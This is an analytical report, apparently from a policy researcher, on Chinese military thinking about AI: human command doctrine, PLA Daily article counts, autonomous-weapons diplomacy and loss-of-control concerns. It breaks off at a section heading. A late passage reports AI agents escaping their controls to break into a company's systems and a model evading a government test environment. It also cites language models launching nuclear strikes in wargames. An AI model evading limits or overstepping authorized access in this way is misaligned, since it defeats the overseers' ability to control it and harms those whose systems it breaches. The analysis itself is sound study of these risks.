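Evolvability is harder to reconcile with reliability testing, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field soon differs from the version that passed its trials. The review says such self-improvement must remain controllable and safe, but treats this mainly as a problem for future research.

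### Reducing hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents false information as fact. In a March 2025 PLA Daily article, Hu Jianxin told readers to guard against hallucinations, and the RAND team reports that Chinese researchers are exploring ways to reduce them.

Li and colleagues classify hallucination as a risk that arises without an attacker, when a model operates outside the range where it is reliable. They note that defenses against attack do little to prevent it. They describe two types of remedy, neither specific to military models.

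The first fine-tunes the model with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which ship carries which missile. This helps only while the facts are current. If a brigade moved yesterday, a model that relies on last week's graph will give the brigade's old location as if it were current.

The second has the model assess its own answers and check them for consistency. Suppose an officer asks for a missile's range five times and gets 300, 450, 280, 900 and 300 km. The spread suggests the model may be guessing. But if the enemy had published a false figure of 300 km and the training data repeated it, the model might give that answer every time and pass the check.

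### From the benchmark to the battlefield

Failure on a benchmark is more informative than success, because a model that mistakes a truck for a bus after a tiny change to the picture is unlikely to work well in smoke and mud or against a determined enemy. Success shows only that the model can handle the type of interference tested.

The enemy can also change tactics. Li and colleagues cite attackers who regained a high success rate against an existing defense by adapting to it. Suppose a defense cuts the success rate of a known attack from 90% to 10%. If the enemy then makes half of its attempts with a new attack that succeeds 90% of the time, the overall rate rises to 50%. The rate measured on a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks would still be 10%.

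Li and colleagues also complain that most evaluations take place in laboratories and measure one quality at a time. They want realistic, repeatable tests that combine attacks, bad data and equipment faults. For example, a drone might keep its course when smoke blocks its camera because it can navigate by satellite, and when its satellite signal is jammed because it can navigate by camera. It would pass a separate test of each problem but could get lost if both happened at once.

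The RAND team found public reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and simulated training. On faster decision-making and cooperation between machines, it found only conceptual discussion and no concrete applications or published results. Secret programs would not appear in those sources, so outsiders can't tell whether any commander has relied on a tool like WarGraph in an exercise.

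## Who is supposed to stay in control, and what counts as control?

Chinese military writers nearly all agree that AI should assist and the commander should decide. They are less clear about what control involves. It can mean an officer's authority over a strike, the Communist Party's authority over that officer, or a person's ability to stop a weapon after launch. If a brigade commander ignored Beijing but personally approved every strike, the weapons would still be under human control even though the Party had lost control of the brigade.

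### The commander decides

On 31 December 2024, a PLA Daily article argued that AI cannot replace human decision-making in battle because it lacks self-awareness and cannot take responsibility for its choices. Xi Jinping and President Biden had recently agreed that people should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the article applied the principle to command in general. The article recommended that machines analyze data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. It also favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes".

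These two recommendations both fit the slogan that the commander decides, but they put the human decision at different points. When software suggests a target and a colonel approves it, the human decision comes last. It comes first when the colonel writes a plan and drones carry it out, and the drones may then choose particular targets an hour later.

Militaries describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is launched. Lim (2026) found in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA Daily uses the same three terms and describes commanders as delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. The doctrine therefore doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

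The newspaper's main argument for human command is about responsibility. According to a 2025 article that Lim cites, only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This is a reason to have someone answer for a strike, but it doesn't establish how much that person must know or be able to prevent. For example, an officer could accept responsibility for 50 drones but be able to watch only three.

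Some PLA authors doubt that responsibility would rest clearly with the commander. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) describes a 2020 PLA Daily article in which Wu and Qiao warned of a "diffusion of responsibility" among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. For example, a drone might bomb a clinic because its developers trained it on too few pictures of clinics, its testers missed the gap, and an officer sent it to a town. Punishing only the officer would leave the same gap in the next drone's training.

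In March 2021, the newspaper printed a debate on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in war. Liang expected them to eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire". Metcalf considers these views nearly opposite and concludes that the PLA was still undecided. The two views may be closer than Metcalf suggests, because a person can fire an unmanned drone's weapons remotely.

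Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology, also writing in 2021, thought the best weapon possible with the technology of the time combined human judgment with automation. Their view could change as machines improve. Metcalf found no published PLA policy on the ethics of military AI that would settle the matter.

### How often the newspaper repeats it

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Party control. Of these, Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander and not a machine. Lim identified such articles by searching for phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", and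 for combinations of keywords near each other. Neither human readers nor an automated classifier sorted the articles.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.60 |
| Affirm the human commander's authority | 45 | 153 | 3.40 |
| Affirmations as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.31 |

Most of the increase in affirmations reflects the growth in AI coverage. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have printed about 117 affirmations in 2025, so only about 36 of the 153 need another explanation.

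A fairer comparison would use only articles that link AI to command, because an article about software for repairing trucks has no reason to mention who orders a strike. Lim reports that this group "roughly tripled". If it exactly tripled, affirmations rose by 13% relative to it, but if it grew 3.4-fold, they only kept pace. The counts show that the newspaper kept repeating the principle as it wrote more about AI, but they are weak evidence that it became more insistent.

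Keyword counts also include false matches. An article about American "human-in-the-loop" rules might count as an affirmation even if its author was criticizing them. The 2021 debate might count too, although one of its two authors expected machines to do nearly all the fighting. These errors matter most if they become more common over time. Suppose 5% of the matches were false in 2018 and 20% were false in 2025, because the phrases had become fashionable. The increase in the share would then shrink from 31% to about 10%. Readers could estimate the real error rates by checking a random sample of matches from each year.

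Lim accepts that the counts measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way and can't show what officers privately believe.

### The Party's command of the army

The PLA Daily defends human command mostly in professional military language. In Lim's collection, references to commanders, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to Party control by well over 20 to one. The argument is still political, because an officer's authority in the PLA comes from the Party.

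Metcalf, a researcher at the University of Virginia, found that PLA writers treat military ethics as a political matter under the Party's guidance. Training encourages selflessness and collective spirit, and a 2017 slogan begins "Follow the Party!" Metcalf argues that the PLA's overriding ethical problem with AI is therefore how to benefit from autonomous weapons while giving the Party the absolute control it demands.

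The evidence for this tension is indirect. None of the texts on AI ethics that Metcalf read discusses the Party's role, perhaps because their authors took it for granted. Metcalf inferred the tension by comparing these texts with general PLA writing on ethics. The review also describes giving AI control of a weapon as unacceptable in PLA doctrine. This seems too strong, since the PLA Daily accepts limited delegation.

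Autonomous weapons would change how the Party controls force. They could strengthen central control, because software has no faction or career, and an order could go from Beijing to 100 drones without passing through a colonel who might refuse it. But the Party's usual tools, such as political commissars, promotions and investigations, work on people. A commissar can question an officer about a strange decision but can't question a neural network in the same way. The Party would have to rely on engineers to explain what the software might do, and on radio links to change the weapons' orders.

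Xi's position makes delegation more sensitive. The Chairman Responsibility System gives him, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, personal authority over the armed forces. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, describes this as absolute control over military decisions, planning and personnel. He has been removing many officers, but one person can't supervise thousands of strikes, so he still has to rely on officers, machines or both.

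### The purges and the machines

The current wave of purges began with the Rocket Force's leadership in July 2023, according to China Leadership Monitor. In January 2026, investigators turned to Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that the official explanations included corruption and undermining the Chairman Responsibility System. By September, the Politburo had expelled both men from the Party and the military, The Straits Times reported in *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). PLA Daily said in an editorial that their removal would promote the military's "purity and honour", according to The New Indian Express's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*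 (2026).

Lim argues that Xi's distrust of the army's competence explains both the purges and the investment in AI. When the essay appeared in August 2026, the commission's only remaining members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. That March, Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders might use AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for that idea in the PLA Daily, which was calling commanders irreplaceable while Xi was removing them.

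The contradiction is smaller than it appears. The articles Lim found give authority to human commanders, and an inexperienced general is still a human commander. A loyal general who had never planned an operation could satisfy the doctrine by approving one of three options drafted by a computer. Drafting those options also fits the principle that AI assists. The doctrine would fail in practice if the general always approved the first option, but there is no way to tell from newspaper articles whether that happens.

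Lim's second argument is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report what the leadership wants to hear, and a decision-support system would then use those reports. Suppose two brigades have 100 vehicles each, of which 70 work, but each brigade reports 95. An operation requires 180 working vehicles, so a planning model assigns both brigades, and only 140 vehicles set out. If the brigades had also faked their exercise results, the model would have had no record of earlier shortages to learn from.

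The problem mainly affects software that relies on human reports, such as systems that plan supplies or assess readiness. A program that finds submarines from sonar recordings doesn't use readiness reports, so Lim considers it much less vulnerable.

China's military leaders know about false reporting. Lim notes that new disciplinary rules from late 2025 banned units from faking their combat readiness or inventing training results. The PLA Daily used the term 数据造假 ("data fabrication") six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, it printed about 340 articles that linked AI to training data or data quality, but Lim found none that connected pressure from the purges to bad data for military AI.

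That silence may simply reflect censorship, as Lim acknowledges. An author could hardly write in the Central Military Commission's newspaper that its chairman's campaign encourages officers to lie. Lim also argues that an army can't address a problem it can't name where it "thinks aloud". But Lim underestimates what the PLA can do in private, because engineers could describe the problem in its classified journals and internal reports without blaming Xi.

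The newspaper data also do not show that falsified reports have entered any AI system or that Xi intends machines to replace generals. The reasons for the removals are uncertain. Pacific Forum says Zhang Youxia resisted Xi's personal system of command, while some analysts Lim cites suspect a dispute over the pace of modernization.

Xi is promoting military AI while also replacing some commanders. Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026) reports that he told a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should strengthen its use of unmanned intelligent technologies. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. If these generals gain experience, there will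 be less reason to use AI to compensate for weak commanders.

### What China tells other governments

China's diplomats define control mainly by what a person can do to a weapon. They have set out their position under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In April 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries calling for a ban.

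China limited its call for a ban to the use of fully autonomous weapons, so countries could still have developed and stored them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The contest was consistent with the proposed ban, which would have done little to restrict research.

The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military AI more broadly. In it, the ministry asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and not to field technology prematurely if it could cause serious harm. It says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also says that a human must remain the "final subject of responsibility",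 and calls for accountability rules and training for operators.

The position paper doesn't require anyone to approve a target before a strike. An operator could launch a weapon, let it choose a target and keep only the power to stop it. China's requirement is looser than the Tsinghua glossary's definition of meaningful human control, which requires human confirmation before a strike. Tsinghua CISS also uses a looser standard in its entry on intelligent weapons, which requires only that people keep the ability to intervene.

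The 2021 paper also doesn't define which weapons are unacceptable. China did that in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which lists five characteristics:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. **Full autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. **No means of termination:** nobody can end the operation once it has started.
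4. **Indiscriminate effect:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Self-directed evolution:** the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The list predates the paper. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces it to a 2018 Chinese proposal.

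China wrote that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" clearly pose significant humanitarian risks, and that countries could consider a treaty banning them. In its view, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if people keep control and can suspend them at any time. Their use must comply with the laws of war, and each country would choose how to regulate them.

### Testing the definition on a loitering munition

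A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into that target. Suppose an operator launches one to find and destroy enemy radars. It can choose a radar by itself, but the operator watches its video and can call it back.

The table compares this munition with two variants that have no radio link after launch. The first still attacks only radars, while the second attacks anything that moves. Engineers finalize the software of all three before launch.

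| Characteristic | Can be recalled | No radio link | No link, attacks anything that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |
| No means of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | Yes |
| Self-directed evolution | No | No | No |
| All five? | No | No | No |

A ban on only those weapons with all five characteristics would cover none of the three weapons. Even the munition that attacks anything that moves would be allowed, because its software doesn't change. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so using that munition would usually be illegal, but a treaty limited to China's category wouldn't prohibit building it.

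If a treaty instead banned lethal weapons with *any* of the other four characteristics, both munitions without a link would be illegal and the recallable one would remain legal. Lethality has to stay a separate condition because banning weapons with any one of the five characteristics would ban ordinary rifles.

Self-directed evolution is the easiest characteristic for a military to avoid, because a developer can freeze a weapon's software before each mission and retrain it between missions. Freezing the software also makes the weapon's test results more useful. Self-directed evolution is the characteristic closest to the fear that AI will escape human control, but a weapon that learns nothing during a mission can still kill the wrong people.

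A munition that has no link to an operator but attacks only radars falls into neither of China's categories. It lacks two of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China could close this gap by proposing to ban every autonomous weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones, though that would make its proposal much broader.

The operator may not have time to stop the recallable munition. Suppose it dives from 1,000 meters at 100 meters per second, so it hits after ten seconds. The operator sees a school bus beside the radar and takes four seconds to decide to stop the strike. The stop command takes two more seconds to work. The operator can therefore prevent the strike only if the bus appears in the first four seconds. Jamming could also block the command. A treaty that required people to be able to suspend a weapon "at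 any time" would have to specify whether this munition qualifies.

### The critics' reading and China's reasons

Critics think the narrow definition is deliberate. Gerald Mako argues in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that it excludes many of the autonomous weapons China is developing. In Mako's view, China's position lets it support humanitarian principles in public while keeping the option of weapons that a person supervises but doesn't direct. Qiao-Franco and Bode likewise concluded that the definition sets an extremely high threshold for legal regulation.

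Mako also notes that Chinese diplomats say they support a treaty with binding rules "when conditions are ripe", meaning once countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for work on such rules to be completed. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

To justify its approach, China argued in the 2022 paper that attacking a target involves several steps, including observation and decision, and that autonomy in some of them doesn't necessarily cause indiscriminate harm. For instance, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself doesn't kill anyone. Chinese officials also argue that a general ban could limit peaceful uses of the technology and weaken a country's legitimate defense, because autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on the battlefield.

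The paper cites as a model the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that measure distance or guide bombs. China argues that a narrow ban on a plainly unacceptable weapon is easier to achieve than a broad one. However, the laser protocol identifies banned weapons by a single purpose, while China's proposal would ban only weapons that have all five of the characteristics it lists.

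Chinese delegates also rejected the claim that their definition is narrow. In interviews for Qiao-Franco and Bode's study, quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, some of them said that rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a good reason to act early against full autonomy, but it doesn't explain why a ban should cover a weapon with no human oversight only if it also kills indiscriminately and evolves.

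China's support for a treaty still depends on agreement among governments. Its *Working paper* of November 2025 again called the conventional weapons treaty the best forum and stressed consensus, which gives every member a veto. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which China submitted to the UN in April 2025, proposed a system for testing military AI according to risk. Such a system could be useful even without a ban, but the submission gave no risk levels or pass marks.

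Talks failed to produce binding rules on 21 November 2026, but China's definition was not the immediate obstacle. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the United States also helped weaken the text. Governments agreed only to work on an "instrument" by consensus. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that they would have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

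### The Defense Ministry's statement of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin invoked human control to criticize American military use of AI. He was answering a reporter's question about American demands that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of AI, and about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty.

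Jiang also criticized letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", which implies that some influence is acceptable. He didn't say how much, or name any Chinese rule that sets a limit. He was answering a question about American conduct, so his statement is better evidence of how China wants to compare itself with the United States than of what a Chinese officer may delegate to AI.

The recallable munition described above is compatible with both the English and Chinese versions of the statement, because a person launches it and can stop it. The munition with no radio link conflicts with the English version, which puts all relevant weapon systems under human control. The Chinese version requires only that people take the lead, and an officer who chose the area and the time of launch could argue that this met the requirement.

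## Do they worry about AI that escapes human control?

Chinese military authors often write about AI that makes mistakes, but few of their published texts discuss AI that resists correction. An operator can lose control of a drone because an enemy jams its radio link, but a more capable system might block the link itself to stop the operator from ending the mission. Civilian regulators in China have discussed dangers like the second since 2024.

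### What RAND read

The broadest recent survey is the March 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at RAND. They reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles came from 16 journals that PLA institutions publish or that PLA researchers often write for. Judging by their titles, seven of the journals cover general computing, AI or automation, and six cover weapons, command systems or electronic warfare. The other three belong to military universities. None specializes in strategy, law or international relations.

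The team also searched PLA Daily and state television by keyword, and reviewed all journal articles by faculty of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. Many journals did not offer full texts online, so for some articles the team had only an abstract or summary. Abstracts usually describe methods and results, while warnings about risks are more likely to come near the end of a paper. The team could therefore have missed passing remarks about loss of control, but probably not whole articles about it.

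The study is slightly inconsistent about what it covers. Its introduction attributes the 100-plus articles to the journals, but its appendix includes news and commentary in that total. It also cites a few papers from 2019 to 2022, before its stated period. More importantly, it doesn't count how many articles raise each risk, so "little attention" is the researchers' overall impression.

### The weaknesses PLA authors admit

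The researchers whose work RAND read do not expect AI to remove uncertainty from war. Two of them wrote that it might "change the nature of the fog of war". The table shows the main weaknesses the researchers acknowledge.

| Weakness | What the authors fear | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Sensors work poorly underwater, and there are few records of complex air combat | More collection, common measurement rules, synthetic data |
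| Poor AI literacy | Officers may not know what to ask a model or when to doubt it | A standard curriculum and a library of example cases |
| Backdoors and other attacks | Enemies could exploit hidden flaws, or strike the computing centers and power plants that AI needs | Vulnerability assessments, detection of malicious code |
| Hallucination | A model may present false information as fact | Research on reducing it |
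| Information cocoons | Users may see only what the AI shows them and miss other intelligence or options | RAND reports no specific remedy |

Poor AI literacy is a greater problem for the PLA because it already doubts its officers' judgment. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. An officer who can't assess a situation unaided is unlikely to notice when a model's assessment is wrong. One paper suggests lending PLA personnel to large national construction projects that use AI so they can practice working with it.

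Some scholars also worry that people will overlook a machine's errors because no person would make them. For example, a supervisor who checked only for mistakes a tired analyst might make, such as confusing two similar tanks, would miss a model mistaking a bridge for a tank because of a shadow.

These are all weaknesses of AI as a tool. Better data and training could reduce them without anyone asking whether a system might act against its users' wishes.

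RAND's summary, which Wang and colleagues posted with the study, says that many PLA "decisionmakers" are starting to recognize such challenges. The people quoted are mainly academics and officers in various units, and one is a submarine academy cadet who spoke on television. Their comments show that these worries circulate in the PLA, but not that its top commanders share them.

### The topics that hardly appear

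The RAND team found little discussion of four dangers that Western specialists often raise:

- uncontrolled AI agency, meaning systems that pursue aims their users did not set or cannot stop
- the spread of weapons of mass destruction, for instance if AI helped an amateur make a biological weapon
- political instability
- escalation

The study does quote three NUDT researchers who warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad, which would threaten regional stability. Chinese defense researchers write even less about dangers that might come from China's own systems.

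RAND compared Chinese journals that are mostly about engineering with Western literature in general. A fairer comparison would use Western journals on missile guidance and radar, which might also contain little about biological weapons or machines with their own goals.

The omission matters more in papers on swarms and automated strikes than in papers on radar jamming, where AI escaping human control has no obvious relevance. Two officers from an air defense brigade described software that would assign targets to weapons and autonomously complete the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In January 2026, state television reported that NUDT researchers had tested swarm software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. If each of 200 drones needed one decision every ten minutes, the operator would have three seconds per decision. Authors who propose such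 systems have good reason to ask what happens if the machines stop following the plan.

RAND offers three possible explanations for the silence. PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them. They may discuss the risks only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may leave them to civilian AI safety researchers.

Secrecy alone cannot explain the lack of discussion of escalation, because PLA authors published on it openly between 2020 and 2022. Secrecy could explain why nobody publishes an analysis of how a particular Chinese command system might fail. A division of labor between military and civilian bodies is also a plausible explanation, since civilian bodies do cover loss of control. But it would leave a gap, because a civilian safety researcher without access to a military system can't test whether it obeys a stop command.

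### Why earlier work found so much on escalation

RAND and CSET probably differ on escalation mostly because they read different journals. CSET's Bresnick searched mainly for articles that paired AI with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, while RAND read mostly technical journals. RAND's 16 journals include none of the seven that supplied the most articles to Bresnick's study.

How common a concern appears can depend heavily on which journals someone reads. Suppose a country publishes 1,000 articles on military AI, 900 in engineering journals and 100 in strategy journals, and that 1% of the engineering articles and 60% of the strategy articles discuss escalation. Someone who read 100 of the engineering articles would expect to find one that discusses it, while someone who read the strategy articles would find 60. Both would describe their own sample correctly, but neither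 could tell from it that the overall share is 6.9%.

Other evidence suggests that the concern was common in strategic writing before and after Bresnick's period. CSET reported in 2020 that Chinese experts expected AI to weaken strategic stability, most often through miscalculation or escalation. During RAND's period, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) that American military AI could encourage a preemptive nuclear strike and escalate crises. Both work at civilian universities in Shanghai, and their article appeared in an international affairs journal. They wanted China to strengthen its own intelligent forces while promoting global rules and cooperation with the United States.

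The notes to Yuan (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, also cite a 2024 article in *Strategic Decision Research* on how military AI changes the balance between attack and defense. That journal is not among RAND's 16 journals either.

PLA authors may still have lost interest in escalation after 2022. To find out, someone would have to run the same search on the same journals for both periods.

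### "Politically reliable" AI

RAND found no PLA journal article or report specifically about making AI "politically reliable". This is surprising for an army that answers to the Party, particularly because other Chinese government departments were regulating AI output. Some of their rules penalize output that defames the PLA.

The researchers suggest that the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements. They add that someone would need to check whether this assumption is justified or even practical.

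The phrase could also refer to two different problems. A politically reliable model might be one that never criticizes the Party, or one that would refuse to help an officer who disobeyed the Party. Filters on a chatbot's answers address only the first problem. A model that praised the Party in every answer might still plan an unauthorized attack for a rebellious general. To prevent that, a command system would have to verify who was giving an order and whether that person had the authority to give it. No article in RAND's sample focused mainly on this second problem.

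### A PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily gave a full page to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its editor's note described as human-level intelligence. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng discussed several of the dangers that RAND found largely missing. RAND searched PLA Daily for that month, but its study doesn't mention the article.

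Both authors work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and argued in 2016 that China must not fall behind on AI.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of work. Foreign analysts therefore disagree about whether policy documents that use it call for human-level AI or just wider use of existing tools. Rong and Hu wrote the Chinese term once and then used the English letters "AGI", according to notes to an English translation on the online forum LessWrong. The translator infers from this that they meant human-level intelligence, and Rong and Hu's arguments support that reading.

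Rong and Hu accept that AGI could make war less likely by reducing miscalculation. But they argue that its opacity would create a new "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident. If AGI also gave the attacker an advantage, the best defense would be to strike first. AGI could therefore make war more likely even if it worked well.

The paper then describes a dilemma about deterrence. If a country refuses to let AGI fire weapons, its threats will frighten enemies much less, but if it allows this, machines will decide who lives and dies. The paper cites an experiment in which language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. It attributes the experiment to Cornell University, though the researchers were at Stanford and other institutions. Press reports often made the same mistake because Cornell hosted the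 website where the study appeared.

They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They ask whether people could really control a powerful AGI, and leave the question open.

They also repeat a warning by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that computers wouldn't need killer robots if they could persuade people to pull the trigger. This is a problem for the PLA's usual answer, that the commander decides. Suppose an AGI were pursuing a strike on a bridge and showed the commander only the intelligence that favored it. The commander would make the final decision, as doctrine requires, but the AGI would have controlled the outcome.

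The authors' solutions are much less developed than their fears. They say AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values, but don't explain how to achieve either. They also tell readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious, and to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

The translator found no follow-up in PLA writing from 2025 and 2026, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek. The translator still thinks it would be wrong to assume that China's top leaders have not considered AGI. They may have, but an article by two academics is weak evidence of that. PLA Daily's editors did consider the subject fit to print, which counts against the idea that it was too sensitive to publish openly.

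### A military review that urges limits on strong AI

A year earlier, *A Review of the Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Field* (Liao Wei, Wang Xiangyu and Li Hongwei, 2024) called for strict limits on "strong AI" (强人工智能), meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. Liao belonged to a numbered unit in Korla, Xinjiang, Wang to the Xinjiang Military District, and Li to the Army Engineering University. The paper appeared in 智能安全, a journal whose title could mean either AI safety or AI security. An institute of the Academy of Military Sciences publishes the journal, which is not among RAND's 16.

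Most of the review is about ordinary uses of AI: help with command decisions, training, control of unmanned vehicles and target recognition. Liao and colleagues considered all existing AI "weak" and wanted China to develop it actively for military use. But they made an exception for the "singularity", the hypothetical point after which AI would outgrow human understanding and control. Given that prospect, they wrote, the military should strictly control its use of strong AI to prevent outcomes unfavorable to humanity.

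This advice depends on someone recognizing when weak AI has become strong. Abilities may improve gradually and unevenly, so a model could be poor at planning a battle but good at breaking into computers. If the PLA waited for AI to match people at everything before applying strict controls, it might apply them too late. The abstract includes no test for strong AI or description of the controls.

### How civilian bodies treat loss of control

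Chinese civilian regulators describe the danger in more detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw an AI Safety Governance Framework released in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls it the first such Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario, in which future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control.

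Version 2.0, which the regulator published on 15 September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. It also made preventing loss of control a governance principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival and development. 失控 ("loss of control") therefore has a much narrower and more alarming meaning here than in articles about escalating crises.

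In May 2026, the regulator and other bodies issued more practical guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws.

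Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and he called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). In September, China's deputy UN representative, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

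Two incidents that summer made the danger less hypothetical. The Straits Times reports that in July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Neither case involved a system competing with humanity for power, but both showed that models could evade limits set by people. Military articles from 2024 and early 2025 predate both incidents.

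### Does this work reach the military?

Officers have had the chance to read the civilian message on the military's news site, which carried Xinhua's commentary on Xi's speech two days after he gave it. The site's theory column also ran an article titled *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Master the swift horse of AI"), which echoes an image Xi used for AI. But the Xinhua commentary is about civilian law and international cooperation, and contains no instructions for weapons or command systems.

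Xie Siqiang's *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (PLA Daily, 15 September 2026) is better evidence, because Xie works at the Academy of Military Sciences. Xie warns that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Technical progress, in Xie's view, must always remain in human hands. Xie also praises the Global AI Governance Initiative, so civilian policy language has reached at least one military researcher, but doesn't mention Framework 2.0 or the possibility that AI might copy itself or seek power.

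Xie's article also had a diplomatic purpose. It introduced that week's Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference in Beijing that drew delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). At the forum the next day, Defense Minister Dong Jun urged countries to tighten control over AI, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. Xie's recommendations all concern international rules and dialogue, not how the PLA should test or restrict its own systems.

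The PLA could adapt some of the civilian rules without much difficulty. The guidelines on agents would suit a program that drafts supply plans for a brigade, because its developers could test whether it stops on command and whether an officer can reverse its actions. The internet regulator and a department of the Central Military Commission have issued joint rules on online military information, so they could do the same for AI agents. None of these military texts describes such rules, or a trial that tested whether a PLA system would obey a stop command when it had a reason to ignore it.

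## Do the military's purchases reflect these concerns?

The PLA's public purchase notices reflect some of the worries in Chinese journals much better than others. Units have tried to buy more data, protection against hackers, and algorithms that work despite enemy interference. Foreign studies of the notices describe no request for a system that explains its conclusions or waits for a person's approval. But those studies cover unclassified and mostly small projects, and they don't mention looking for such requests.

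### How CSET collected the notices

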